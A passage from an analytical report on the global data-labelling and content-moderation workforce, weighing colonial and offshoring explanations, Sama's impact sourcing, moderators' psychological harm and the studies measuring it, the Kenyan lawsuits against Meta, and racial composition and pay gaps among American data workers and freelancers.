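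Apartheid in South Africa separated people by race in law, and nothing comparable governs data work. The word "apartheid" is better understood as describing an unequal outcome than as explaining its cause. Platforms earn most of their advertising revenue in rich countries, so even a company that cared only about profit would moderate most heavily there. The questionnaire that accompanied the map did not compare African workers with people of other origins in the same job, so it cannot show that employers treated African workers differently because of race.

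### Wages, time zones and schooling

The main rival explanation is ordinary offshoring, in which companies move whatever work they can to places with lower wages, as they did with clothing factories and call centres long before AI. Time zones and language schooling may determine which low-wage country they choose. The table applies these factors to seven cases. Casilli and colleagues describe the flows from Africa, Latin America and Asia, and *Where does AI come from?* (2025) adds Egyptian companies that work for clients in China and the Gulf. The last row covers a rural county in north-western China, where the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, profiles an annotator called Zhang Na.

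| Workers | Main clients | Shared language | Former colony of the client's country | Time difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | United States | No | No | 0 to 1 hour from New York |
| Kenya | United States | English | No | 7 to 8 hours from New York |
| India | United States | English | No | 9½ to 10½ hours from New York |
| Philippines | United States | English | Yes | 12 to 13 hours from New York |
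| Madagascar | France | French | Yes | 1 to 2 hours |
| Egypt (some labelling companies) | China and the Gulf | Arabic, with the Gulf only | No | 5 to 6 hours from China, 0 to 2 from the Gulf |
| North-western China | Chinese companies | Chinese | Does not apply | None |

Lower wages than in the client's home region are the one condition that probably holds in every row. The search for lower wages therefore explains why the work leaves Paris or San Francisco, and it accounts for more cases than any other explanation. It explains little about where the work goes next. A French company that compared only wages would have had as much reason to choose nearby Mozambique, which is also very poor but was a Portuguese colony rather than a French one.

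Time zones help explain why the work settled in Venezuela and Madagascar. A client can talk to workers there during its own office hours, and the theft-detection service needed an answer within a minute. But most labelling can wait overnight, and India and the Philippines became centres of outsourcing despite being almost half a day from New York. Casilli and colleagues also found that some workers in Venezuela started very early in the morning to match their clients' business day, which makes more sense for clients in Europe than in New York.

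English schooling does more to explain why the work went to Kenya, India and the Philippines, especially moderation and chatbot work, which requires understanding idiom and tone. It does not explain why work went to Venezuela, where workers translated the instructions themselves, or Madagascar, where French was the useful language.

Schooling is also part of the colonial explanation rather than an alternative to it. Kenyans and Indians learn English at school largely because Britain ruled them, and Filipinos because the United States did. Comparing only countries with the same language would hide the influence of colonial rule, just as comparing only MTurk workers with equal experience can hide the effect of childcare. The languages and institutions that colonial rule left behind can affect where clients send work, even when no client thinks about empire. This influence need not favour the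 former ruler, since American companies now benefit from the English that Britain brought to Kenya.

Colonial history is most useful for explaining why work went to one poor country rather than another equally poor one. Casilli and colleagues traced work done in Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon and Senegal to Europe, often through intermediaries in Morocco and Tunisia. France once ruled all or part of each of these countries. But the researchers chose to study French-, Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries and found many of their companies through French clients, so they were more likely to find French connections than others. A fairer test would use a list of all the labelling contracts that French companies sign, in every country.

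Casilli and colleagues prefer a different historical explanation for Latin America. Spain and Portugal colonised the region, but its data work goes mainly to the United States. They call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the 1823 American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. They conclude that old colonial ties and present-day politics matter equally, but offer no way to measure either.

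China fits the colonial account least well. Its companies have a large annotation workforce at home, much of it in poorer inland areas, so the wage gap is between regions of one country and need not involve a European power or a former colony. Chinese companies have also begun to buy labour abroad. The owner of a data company in Egypt told researchers that staff in a suburb of Cairo checked footage from Chinese facial-recognition cameras. A search for lower wages would explain both developments. Calling them a new kind of empire would stretch the colonial theory to cover any rich buyer and any poor seller, and colonial history would no longer be part of the explanation.

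### Hardship and the share of women

Rich countries have data workers too. In 2019 France had 23 platforms and about 260,000 people using them, many for tasks that depend on French language and culture. Casilli and colleagues therefore describe AI companies as drawing on disadvantaged groups, which may make up most of a country's population or a small part of it. This description fits north-western China and France as well as Venezuela, but it is so broad that few cases could contradict it.

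Casilli and colleagues also apply the idea to gender. In Venezuela the crisis hit almost everyone, and young men with technical training competed hardest for the work. In Brazil, which is richer and more unequal, the platforms attracted people whom the formal labour market had left out. Of the 477 Brazilians who answered a 2023 survey on Microworkers, nearly two-thirds were women, and women were more likely than men to be unemployed or looking after children. Respondents' average family income was about 30 per cent below the national figure. Only about a third depended entirely on platforms.

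The Brazilian and French results fit Ipeirotis's account of women working for extra income. But the four-country study's contrast between Venezuelan men and Brazilian women may not hold elsewhere, because the study includes no country like Germany or Spain, where few people relied on platforms but most workers were men.

The type of employer also affects who does the work. Most platform workers in Egypt are men, but *Where does AI come from?* reports that some labelling companies there hire mostly young, unmarried women with a university education, who stay for two or three years before they start a family or move elsewhere. Managers at these companies choose whom to hire, whereas platform workers sign themselves up.

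## Whom do labelling companies recruit, and who gets the harmful material?

Anyone with an internet connection can try to join an open platform, but a labelling company picks its staff. Its managers decide whether to recruit unemployed people in a slum or engineers on a university campus, and then which recruits will outline cars in images and which will watch videos of killings. Companies publish little about either decision, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, lawsuits and the few figures they release.

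### Hiring people in poverty

Impact sourcing, which Alamo practises in Argentina, began in the late 2000s as an attempt to reduce poverty through outsourcing. The Rockefeller Foundation promoted it, and its best-known pioneer was Leila Janah, who founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit. Sama has since become a for-profit company. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) compared Sama's claims with accounts from its workers and managers in Kenya and Uganda.

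Sama chooses entry-level staff by their previous earnings, work history, education and neighbourhood. Applicants who qualify take a ten-day course and receive $5 a day for travel and meals. In early 2023 the company reported that, of the people it had hired this way in Nairobi, 70 per cent had been living on less than $1.90 a day, 76 per cent had been unemployed or short of work, and 59 per cent came from informal settlements or low-income areas.

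Only 30 per cent had faced barriers to higher education, and some managers preferred graduates, who learned the work faster. At the centre in Gulu, in northern Uganda, nearly everyone the researchers met had a bachelor's degree, and a supervisor said that the company now hired nobody without one. Graduates can still be poor, and an unemployed graduate in a Nairobi slum meets three of Sama's four criteria. But hiring graduates leaves fewer jobs for poor people without degrees.

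In India, the industry association NASSCOM found that more than 80 per cent of annotation employees came from rural, semi-rural or underserved backgrounds, according to FiftyTwo's *Human Touch*. Most annotation companies there operate in smaller cities. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two annotation centres, describes a typical arrangement, in which a head office in Bangalore wins contracts and passes the work to six centres in smaller cities and towns.

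The NASSCOM figure does not show how many of these workers are Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, or belong to India's indigenous communities. "Underserved" could cover either group, or poor people of any caste. Women from these groups do some of the work, but no published count supports the claim that companies recruit them in particular.

China has dozens of government-backed schemes that bring labelling jobs to poor rural areas with the help of companies such as Alibaba and JD, according to *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022). The paper does not report who gets the jobs or what the jobs pay.

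Refugees do the work because many countries limit the jobs open to them. Roukaya al-Hammada studied Syrian refugees in Lebanon for the Data Workers' Inquiry and took her title from a worker's remark, "If I had another job, I would not accept data annotation tasks". In Finland, some prisons offer labelling as prison work. The inmates classify Finnish text, for which companies cannot easily find cheaper workers abroad. Prisoners have even less choice of employer than refugees, though few prisoners appear to do this work.

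### Engineers who label images

Wang and her co-authors found a very different workforce from the one impact sourcing is meant to employ. They interviewed 25 Indian annotators, 14 men and 11 women, all of whom had a degree in engineering or technology. The annotators said companies required one, and managers described similar rules in Nepal, Kenya and the Philippines. A manager said a degree was a quick way to check that applicants could read English and use a computer.

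The annotators in the sample are probably more educated than Indian annotators in general. A recruitment agency found the participants, the interviews were in English, and most annotators worked on self-driving cars. Someone labelling regional-language text in a village centre would have been unlikely to take part.

Many companies also tested applicants' programming, although none of the 25 annotators had to write code in the job. More than half had expected labelling to lead to a career in AI engineering. Only one had moved into data science, and he credited online courses. Most annotators were promoted to quality checker, often within about six months, but only two of the 25 had risen above senior checker. One woman said her salary never rose from year to year at any company. Managers reported that annotators typically stayed 12 to 18 months.

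Experience could even be a disadvantage. One annotator said companies preferred newcomers for long projects because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people for a couple of months at a time. Targets rose as workers met them. Hers went from 30 images a day to 40, 50 and finally 65, and she was not paid for the extra hours. Even so, most of the 25 spoke fairly positively about annotation, and several were proud that AI systems could not work without them.

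### Is a low-paid formal job a benefit?

The best evidence for impact sourcing is an experiment at Sama between 2017 and 2020. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who received training and a job there earned 40 per cent more on average over three years than those who did not. Muldoon and colleagues cite this result alongside the company's own claim that employees' earnings rise to 3.6 times their previous level when they join.

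The two figures are far apart partly because Sama compares a person's pay before and after joining. Many people join when they are out of work, and some would soon have found another job anyway. The experiment allows for this because it also followed people who did not get the Sama job, so its figure is the better measure of what the job adds. That gain, 40 per cent, is large for a poor household.

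Sama also promised a living wage, which it set at 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022 (about $200). Muldoon and colleagues saw a payslip with basic pay of 23,805 shillings, 13 per cent less, and a worker told them that newcomers started on 20,000. In Gulu the basic pay of the lowest-paid staff was 2 to 24 per cent below the company's own living wage figure. Managers replied that everyone reached the living wage with bonuses and benefits included, and that high inflation had raised the target. By most accounts Sama still paid more than its competitors in the region.

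Job insecurity was a bigger problem than low pay for many staff. Managers described yearly contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts for one or three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. The company could draw on about 1,000 people on the bench, another 2,000 who had finished the training course and some 40,000 applicants. Workers knew how easily the company could replace them, and some skipped lunch or worked unpaid Saturdays to meet their targets.

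Sama changed several of these practices after the researchers presented their findings. Between August and November 2023 it raised basic pay to the living wage, made 12 months the standard contract, and set up systems to end unpaid overtime. The researchers raised its fair work score from 0 to 5 out of 10, and some workers confirmed the changes. Public criticism can therefore improve conditions without driving a company out of business. But Sama still depended on its clients, as the sudden end of the Meta glasses contract in 2026 showed.

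### Women inside the offices

Sama says women hold more than half of its entry-level jobs. Muldoon and colleagues give no figure for managers, so it is unclear whether women are promoted at the same rate as men. Wang and her co-authors do not say which of their annotators' jobs were held by women. Workforces at other labelling companies range from mostly men in Madagascar to mostly women at some Egyptian firms.

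Muldoon and colleagues heard no reports of unequal pay between men and women at Sama, but they heard of other unequal treatment. Women said that managers avoided paying for the three months' leave promised to new parents by putting pregnant workers on the bench shortly before the birth. One woman said this had happened to five to seven of her friends. Interviewees also said that male managers offered women jobs or contract renewals in return for sex. One called it "just very common", and a worker at another centre also said that many managers did it.

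Sama arranged most of the 46 interviews, which probably discouraged complaints, so the researchers also spoke to current and former staff whom the company had not chosen. They held follow-up interviews on harassment with a smaller group. Accounts from different centres were similar, so the harassment was probably not isolated, but there were too few interviews to show how many women experienced it. Sama later began a campaign against sexual harassment.

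Shift work is harder to assess, because no study here reports how many women worked nights. Night work might be more dangerous or harder to arrange for women with children. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024), a worker-led inquiry, reports that Sama's content moderators covered the full day in four shifts, two of them overnight. Lethabo Lubanzi, a South African man, told Gebrekidan that he had chosen the night shift for about two years to escape the bullying and rivalry of the daytime office.

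### Moderators recruited for their languages

Most of Sama's staff in Nairobi never moderated social media. Gebrekidan estimates that about 1,500 people labelled data in the main building, while just over 200 moderated Facebook posts in a separate office behind it. Some of the labelling was disturbing too. Time revealed in 2023 that the text Sama's staff classified for ChatGPT described sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an extension of the work that outsourcing companies were already doing for social media.

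The NZ Herald reports that the Facebook work came to Nairobi in 2019, when Meta asked Sama to moderate posts in African languages. Meta had faced accusations that hate speech was spreading unchecked in countries at war, including Ethiopia. In Kenya, Sama could not find enough speakers of every language it needed, so it hired people across the continent and moved them to Nairobi.

Recruiting by language affected what each person saw. People Sama hired for an Ethiopian language reviewed posts from Ethiopia, which was at war from late 2020 to 2022. Gebrekidan, who is Ethiopian, worked at Sama for roughly the same period, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. Coda Story (2023) describes a former university teacher from Ethiopia, given the pseudonym Wabe, who recognised friends in the material within weeks of starting.

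Gebrekidan reports that moderators had to decide on each item within 50 seconds. That is at least 576 items in an eight-hour shift, which fits another Ethiopian moderator's estimate of 500 to 1,000 a day in The Standard's *Facebook moderators narrate of horror tales behind Meta's walls*. Pay was about 40,000 shillings a month after tax, and Sama raised it by 20,000 after Time wrote about the office in 2022. Some recruits hadn't known what the job was, and one Kenyan told Gebrekidan that he had expected to work in a call centre.

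Migrants also found it harder to leave. Moderators for TikTok and Meta told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they had arrived on short work permits, which outsourcing companies were supposed to replace but often did not. Without a valid permit they could not safely visit their families, and one man said police who stopped him asked for money. Another said a Nigerian colleague had taken her own life after trying for some time to get home. Some of the refugees Gebrekidan interviewed would have lost the right to stay in Kenya if they had lost their jobs.

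### Abuse videos in India and sexual chatbots in Kenya

Much recent reporting concerns women in India who label violent and sexual material at home. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* cites a February 2026 report in *The Guardian* that women make up half or more of the country's annotation workforce. Briefly's *In the end, you feel blank* quotes the same report on Monsumi Murmu, who works on the veranda of her family's home because the mobile signal reaches it. She judges up to 800 videos and images a day, including scenes of sexual violence, while her family does chores indoors.

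Working from home let many women in the West Bengal and Mumbai experiments take a job, but it may leave someone like Murmu more isolated when the material is violent. She has no colleague beside her who has seen the same video, and her family may not know what she is watching. Only two of the eight Indian companies *The Guardian* asked said they provided psychological support (Stephens 2026, *‘In the end, you feel blank’*).

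Men do this work too. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job, exchanging sexual messages with people who believed they were talking to a chatbot. An algorithm assigned him characters, and he played women for male customers and men for female ones. He told Koebler he had developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that the work had damaged his marriage.

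Another Kenyan labeller, Ephantus Kanyugi, outlined wounds in photographs of dead bodies so that an AI system could learn to write autopsy reports. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) also reports that American workers have sued Scale AI over disturbing tasks, such as discussing methods of suicide with a chatbot. The company says it always warns workers beforehand and lets them stop a task at any time. If so, they have more control than Sama's moderators, who had to decide on every item that appeared.

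### How much psychological harm?

Many moderators report nightmares, panic and addiction. To find out how much of this the work caused, a study needs a consistent measure of distress and a comparison group of similar people who did other work. The main studies of African and other outsourced workers rarely have both.

Fasica Gebrekidan interviewed more than 15 of her former colleagues and also used questionnaires. Most described drug dependency, sleep problems or intrusive memories. Like others who have led such inquiries, she had a stake in the dispute, and people who had coped well had less reason to take part.

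*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by the labour-rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. In three of those countries, 76 workers reported 60 incidents of psychological harm, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. One worker can report several incidents, so fewer than 60 may have been harmed. Meta told Equidem that it requires contractors to provide trained on-site support at all hours, and OpenAI said that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

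In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that doctors had diagnosed more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya with severe PTSD. A clinical diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but the proportion who were ill is unclear because Abdelkadir and colleagues, who cite the report, give 140 as both the number examined and the number diagnosed.

| Study | People | Measure | Comparison group |
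|---|---|---|---|
| Gebrekidan | More than 15 former Meta moderators | Interviews and questionnaires | None |
| Equidem | 113 moderators and labellers | Interviews | None |
| Kenyan medical report | About 140 Facebook moderators | Clinical assessment | None reported |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 African moderators, mainly for TikTok and Meta | Two standard questionnaires | 160 moderators in other regions |

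Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey is the only one of the four with a comparison group. They recruited through moderators' online groups and paid $15 for each response. The team included former moderators, one of them a clinical psychologist. Respondents completed a seven-question scale of mental wellbeing and CORE-10, which has ten questions about distress in the past week, each scored from 0 to 4.

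African moderators averaged 21.9 on the CORE-10 distress scale, where scores above 20 indicate moderate-to-severe distress. In an earlier survey, 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas averaged 10.7, and the general population averages 9.9. The African moderators' wellbeing was also lower, at 19.8 against 22.7.

The 11-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the two groups differed in more than region. Most of the African respondents had left moderation, many of them after Sama laid off its whole Facebook team. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. Some of the distress may therefore come from unemployment, the lawsuit or expired permits.

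Moderators in the other regions averaged 10.7, close to the general population's average, which suggests that many of them were no more distressed than people in other jobs. This also counts against a common claim, made by Milagros Miceli of the Data Workers' Inquiry in *The Guardian*, where she said that some moderators might escape psychological harm but that she had "yet to see evidence of that". A low score for one week does not rule out earlier or later harm, and some of the worst-affected people may have already left. But the lower scores elsewhere make working conditions, as well as the material, a likely part of the explanation for the African scores.

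Distress also rose with exposure. The survey measured exposure on a seven-step scale, from rarely seeing harmful material to seeing it several times a day, and CORE-10 scores rose by about 0.9 points with each step. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale would therefore be about 5.4 points, half the gap between the African moderators and the others.

Abdelkadir and colleagues write that 78 per cent of Meta moderators and 47 per cent of TikTok moderators had at least moderate-to-severe distress, but the TikTok figure covers only former moderators. Their counts for all TikTok moderators give 30 of 78, or 38 per cent. The 47 per cent figure is still the fairer comparison, because they surveyed no current Meta moderators. The gap between the platforms largely disappeared when they adjusted for exposure, drug use, employment and other factors.

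The 15 moderators interviewed all found their employers' counselling unhelpful. Several said counsellors passed confidential remarks to managers. One calculated that two counsellors could see 42 people a day from a shift of more than 200.

### Do women, migrants or Africans get the worst of it?

These studies show that outsourced workers do much of the work with harmful material and that many of them suffer as a result. Whether exposure differs by gender, race or migration status is a separate question, and answering it also requires knowing who did the harmless work.

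Suppose a labelling company has 100 women and 100 men, and assigns 40 of them to violent videos. If 20 of the 40 are women, women and men face the same risk. If 32 are women, a woman has a 32 per cent chance of getting the work and a man has an 8 per cent chance. Companies could calculate these rates from their staff lists. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions* reports that some Indian moderators said coaches moved distressed staff to less sensitive queues, so managers evidently know who handles what.

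The available numbers do not show that women get more of the harmful work. Women label abusive material in India, but this may be because they already make up half or more of the workforce. In the African survey, 41 per cent of the moderators were women, while Sama says that women hold over half of its entry-level jobs. These two figures cannot establish that women are less likely than men to moderate, because they describe different groups and the survey covered only people who volunteered to take part.

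Women and men in that survey had similar levels of distress. Men scored about half a point lower on CORE-10 and 1.4 points higher on wellbeing, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures are adjusted for how often people saw harmful material and whether they used drugs or medication, so they would not capture any gender difference that arose through either. They also do not measure what the material means to the viewer. A South African woman told the researchers that after removing videos of men raping and killing women, she no longer went for walks in the evening.

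The evidence is stronger for migrants. Most of the moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues describe had moved to another country for the job, while 36 of the 46 people in the study of Sama's centres were Kenyan or Ugandan, so migrants seem to be more common in moderation than in ordinary labelling. The reason is language and need not involve hostility towards migrants. But as a result, people from countries at war see the most violence from home, and their permits make it hard to quit. It is unknown whether this makes them more distressed than Kenyan moderators, because the survey did not compare the two groups.

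According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a study based on focus groups in Germany and Portugal found that moderators there are typically migrants, and that their visas help shield the platforms from responsibility.

Race is the hardest factor to test. Nearly everyone in the Nairobi offices is African, so comparing workers there cannot show whether race matters. Meta also uses moderators in Ireland, Poland, India and the Philippines, so harmful material does not go only to Africans. Researchers could compare people who moderate similar material for the same client in Nairobi and Dublin to see whether they get the same breaks, counselling and time per item. The existing comparison with other regions mixes clients, companies and kinds of material. It fits the argument that companies take less care of African workers, but it also fits ordinary differences in wages, labour law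 and unemployment.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content for Meta and laid off the 260 moderators. About 185 of them sued Meta and Sama. Gebrekidan, who lost her job at the same time, reports their claim that the companies dismissed them for trying to form a union, and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, refused to hire anyone from Sama. Sama says that it has employed no moderators since March 2023 and that the court asked both sides not to discuss the case with the media, according to News Sniffer's *I was a content moderator for Facebook*.

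Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed the cases to continue, but it did not decide whether the work had made the moderators ill or whether their dismissals were lawful. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former Meta moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings. That is 120 million shillings each, or about 2,000 months of a Sama moderator's pay after the rise.

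Responsibility for the moderators' health was still in dispute when Ngugi (2026) wrote *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* in November. More than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found conditions even worse than in Kenya. The move may not have been a direct response to the lawsuits, but it limits what they can achieve. If Kenyan judges order better treatment, the moderators in Ghana will not benefit unless Ghana enforces similar standards or Meta applies them everywhere.

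### The Data Labelers Association

More than 150 moderators agreed to form the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Data labellers have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which had about 800 members in October 2025. Kanyugi is its vice-president and Asia is its secretary general. The association campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against sweeping confidentiality agreements. In 2025 it was preparing a code of conduct for the large labelling platforms.

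The association cannot rely on a specific law, because Kenya has none on data annotation. Many of its potential members work at home for platforms with no Kenyan office, so they can hardly strike or visit a manager. A code of conduct is voluntary for companies. Sama's reforms in 2023 show that a company will sometimes accept such standards, but Sama had invited the researchers in and depended on its reputation for ethical work. A platform that can block a country's accounts overnight, as Remotasks did in Kenya, has less reason to agree.

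## Does race shape data work inside rich countries?

The United States is a better place than Kenya to test whether race affects data work, because Americans of different races do this work under the same laws and often for the same firms. In the few surveys that ask about race, most American data workers are white, and Hispanic Americans in particular are underrepresented. On MTurk, where clients cannot see who is working, Black and white workers choose tasks that advertise similar pay. The main signs of unequal treatment come from websites that show clients the workers' faces.

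### Who does data work in the United States?

A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour. Of those who gave their gender, 52 per cent were women and 39 per cent men. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80 per cent were white, 10 per cent Hispanic, 9 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander, 8 per cent Black and 3 per cent Native American. The racial and ethnic shares add up to 110 per cent, so some people evidently chose more than one answer.

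A larger survey, reported in Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), covers a single platform, Outlier. The consultancy emailed a random selection of Outlier's American annotators in October 2025 and analysed 914 replies. Women made up 58 per cent of respondents.

The table compares both surveys with the 2020 census and adds the 2016 and 2017 MTurk workers studied by Litman and colleagues. It lists the census twice because people could choose several races in the two recent surveys, but Litman and colleagues seem to have put each worker in one group.

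| Per cent | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | 80 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Oxford Economics (Outlier), 2025 | About 67 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Census, everyone who gave this answer | 71 | 14 | 19 | 7 |
| Litman and colleagues (MTurk), 2016–17 | 76 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Census, one group per person | 58 | 12 | 19 | 6 |

The Hispanic share of each sample is a third to a half of the Hispanic share of the population. Black Americans are about as common on Outlier as in the country, and less common in the other two samples. Asian Americans are twice as common on Outlier as in the population. Moss and Litman write in *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk* that the racial mix on MTurk is close to the country's, apart from a slight shortage of Black workers. The earlier records from their company, CloudResearch, do not support this for Hispanic workers,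 although the two analyses may have counted Hispanic people differently.

Education explains much of the pattern on Outlier, where 84 per cent of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share among American workers. According to the Census Bureau, 59 per cent of Asian adults over 25 had such a degree in 2022, compared with 42 per cent of non-Hispanic white adults, 28 per cent of Black adults and 21 per cent of Hispanic adults. Because the groups differ in size, Asian, Black and Hispanic people each make up about a tenth of American graduates. Outlier therefore has roughly as many Hispanic annotators as it would if it hired graduates at random, and slightly more Black and Asian ones, so the inequality in this case arises in schooling, before people apply.

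Neither recent survey used a representative sample. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and passed it through worker networks. They told people on the opening page of the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* that the results would support efforts to "build worker power", which probably appealed more to workers with a grievance. Recruiting through networks matters more for the racial figures, because friends tend to be of the same race and an invitation that starts among mostly white workers will mostly reach other white workers. The sample also contained at most 13 Black people, and five more would have raised their share from 8 to 11 per cent.

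Random invitations avoid that problem, but the Outlier annotators chose whether to reply, and Oxford Economics does not state how many declined. It also consulted Scale AI, which owns Outlier, when preparing the questions. Scale AI's interest in the results gives more reason to doubt the answers about job satisfaction than to doubt the count of respondents by race.

AI developers could publish their own figures, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, once did. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how developers choose the values and data for their models, summarises Anthropic's 2022 disclosure about the people who rated its early assistant's answers. Anthropic hired prolific MTurk workers and later added freelancers from Upwork. All of them lived in the United States, 68 per cent were white, and there were almost equal numbers of women and men. By 2024 the company was getting this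 work done through several platforms that hire and manage the workers.

Academic researchers publish little about their annotators either. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks from papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. For 90 per cent of the tasks, researchers explained how they had recruited annotators, but they often left out pay and personal background. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective topics such as hate speech report details like annotators' age, gender, nation of residence, nation of origin and political orientation. Their list does not include race, and they also warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive information they do not need.

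### Why gig-work surveys give a different picture

Far more Black and Hispanic Americans do other kinds of platform work. Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences stand out in the U.S. gig workforce* reports an August 2021 survey of 10,348 adults recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Thirty per cent of Hispanic adults had at some time earned money through a gig platform, compared with 20 per cent of Black, 19 per cent of Asian and 12 per cent of white adults. The gap also appears among people under 50, so youth does not explain it.

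Weighting these percentages by each group's share of American adults suggests that roughly 46 per cent of people who have done gig work are white, 32 per cent Hispanic, 15 per cent Black and 7 per cent Asian. The white share is much lower than the 80 per cent in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity sample or the two-thirds on Outlier.

The difference comes from the kind of work. Pew Research Center asked about driving passengers, delivering meals, groceries or parcels, and doing household tasks or errands, with a final option for "something else along these lines". Someone who had only labelled images at home might well have answered no. Delivery work usually requires a vehicle and a city with many customers, while Outlier mostly engages graduates who write fluent English. The racial gaps were especially wide in restaurant and shop deliveries, which 16 per cent of Hispanic adults and 4 per cent of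 white adults had done.

An earlier Pew survey, in 2016, did include online tasks. According to Gig Economy Data Hub's *American Trends Panel*, it counted both filling out surveys for money and selling goods through online classified advertisements. Its total of 24 per cent of adults is therefore too broad to describe data workers.

Adding a question about data work to a random survey would avoid the weaknesses of volunteer samples, but few respondents would report doing any. Litman and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.4 per cent of American adults earn money from microtask platforms in a given month. In a sample the size of Pew's, that is about 41 people, too few to compare racial groups. Researchers would need a sample many times larger, or a platform's permission to draw names at random from its records.

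### Race and pay on MTurk

MTurk requesters normally cannot see a worker's race or gender. Race could still affect earnings indirectly, for instance if workers with fewer other job options accepted worse tasks. Litman and colleagues' figures for the advertised hourly pay of the tasks workers chose provide a test of this.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $4.87 | $4.59 | 28 cents |
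| Black | $4.78 | $4.57 | 21 cents |
| Hispanic | $4.87 | $4.68 | 19 cents |
| Asian | $4.93 | $4.59 | 34 cents |

Black men chose tasks that advertised 9 cents an hour less than white men's, a gap of under 2 per cent. Black women's tasks advertised 2 cents less than white women's. Gender made a larger difference than race in every group. If being Black and being a woman each lowered advertised pay by a fixed amount, Black women's tasks would have averaged about $4.50 an hour. They averaged $4.57, so there is no sign of an extra penalty for being both in the choice of tasks.

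Even the 9-cent gap between Black and white men may be due to chance. Litman and colleagues do not test it, but their estimate of the gap between Black women and Black men has a margin of error of 11 cents either way, and the margin for Black and white men is probably not much smaller.

They do not publish each racial group's earnings adjusted for the time people took. This omission matters because most of the gap between women and men came from how long they took, not which tasks they chose. If Black workers faced more interruptions than white workers, for example because more of them had young children or second jobs, their effective wages could be lower even though the advertised pay for their tasks was nearly the same.

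The paper also contradicts itself about who the Black workers were. Its table of workers' characteristics gives 10.4 per cent of the men and 7.5 per cent of the women as Black, which would make most Black workers men. A later table gives the number of tasks each group completed and the average per worker, and dividing one by the other gives the number of people:

- Black men: 155,652 ÷ 238.36 = 653, or 6.6 per cent of the men
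- Black women: 255,258 ÷ 211.13 = 1,209, or 9.8 per cent of the women

By this count, nearly two-thirds of the Black workers were women. The figures for Asian workers conflict in the same way. The first table probably has the men's and women's columns for race swapped, although swapping them back does not produce an exact match. The second set of figures is more trustworthy because they work out to almost exactly whole numbers of people.

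### Platforms that show names and photographs

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) studied TaskRabbit, where people hire someone nearby for jobs such as cleaning or moving furniture, and Fiverr, where they buy remote work such as logo design or translation. Clients on both sites can often see a worker's name and photograph. Neither site is a data-work platform, but they show what can happen when clients know what a worker looks like.

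In late 2015 Hannák and colleagues collected about 13,500 profiles. The sites did not record race, so the researchers paid MTurk workers to judge each person's gender and race (white, Black or Asian) from the photograph. Two people judged each picture and agreed in more than 85 per cent of cases. This method measures how workers look to strangers, which is what matters if clients discriminate. But it had no category for Hispanic people, and the researchers could not classify 56 per cent of the Fiverr workers, many of whom showed no face.

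On Fiverr, Black workers had 38 per cent fewer reviews than white workers with similar profiles. They averaged 65 reviews against 104, but the medians were 4 and 6, so a small number of very popular sellers account for much of the difference. Black workers also had lower average ratings, at 3.0 against 3.3. Part of this gap probably reflects the gap in reviews, because workers with no ratings seem to have been counted as zeros. Fiverr's scale runs from 1 to 5, yet the median rating of workers without a picture was 0.

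The differences on TaskRabbit were much smaller. Black workers' ratings were significantly lower after adjustment, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the average was 0.97 for Black workers and 0.98 for white workers. TaskRabbit's search results tended to place Black men and white women lower than white men, and Black women higher. The pattern varied by city, and Hannák and colleagues suspect that the ranking software relied on customers' behaviour. On Fiverr they found no link between race and search position.

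Hannák and colleagues compared workers who were similar on measured traits, such as length of membership. This method can show that perceived race is linked to worse feedback, but not that race caused it. The researchers had no measure of work quality, did not know who the customers were, and could not tell whether fewer reviews led to fewer jobs.

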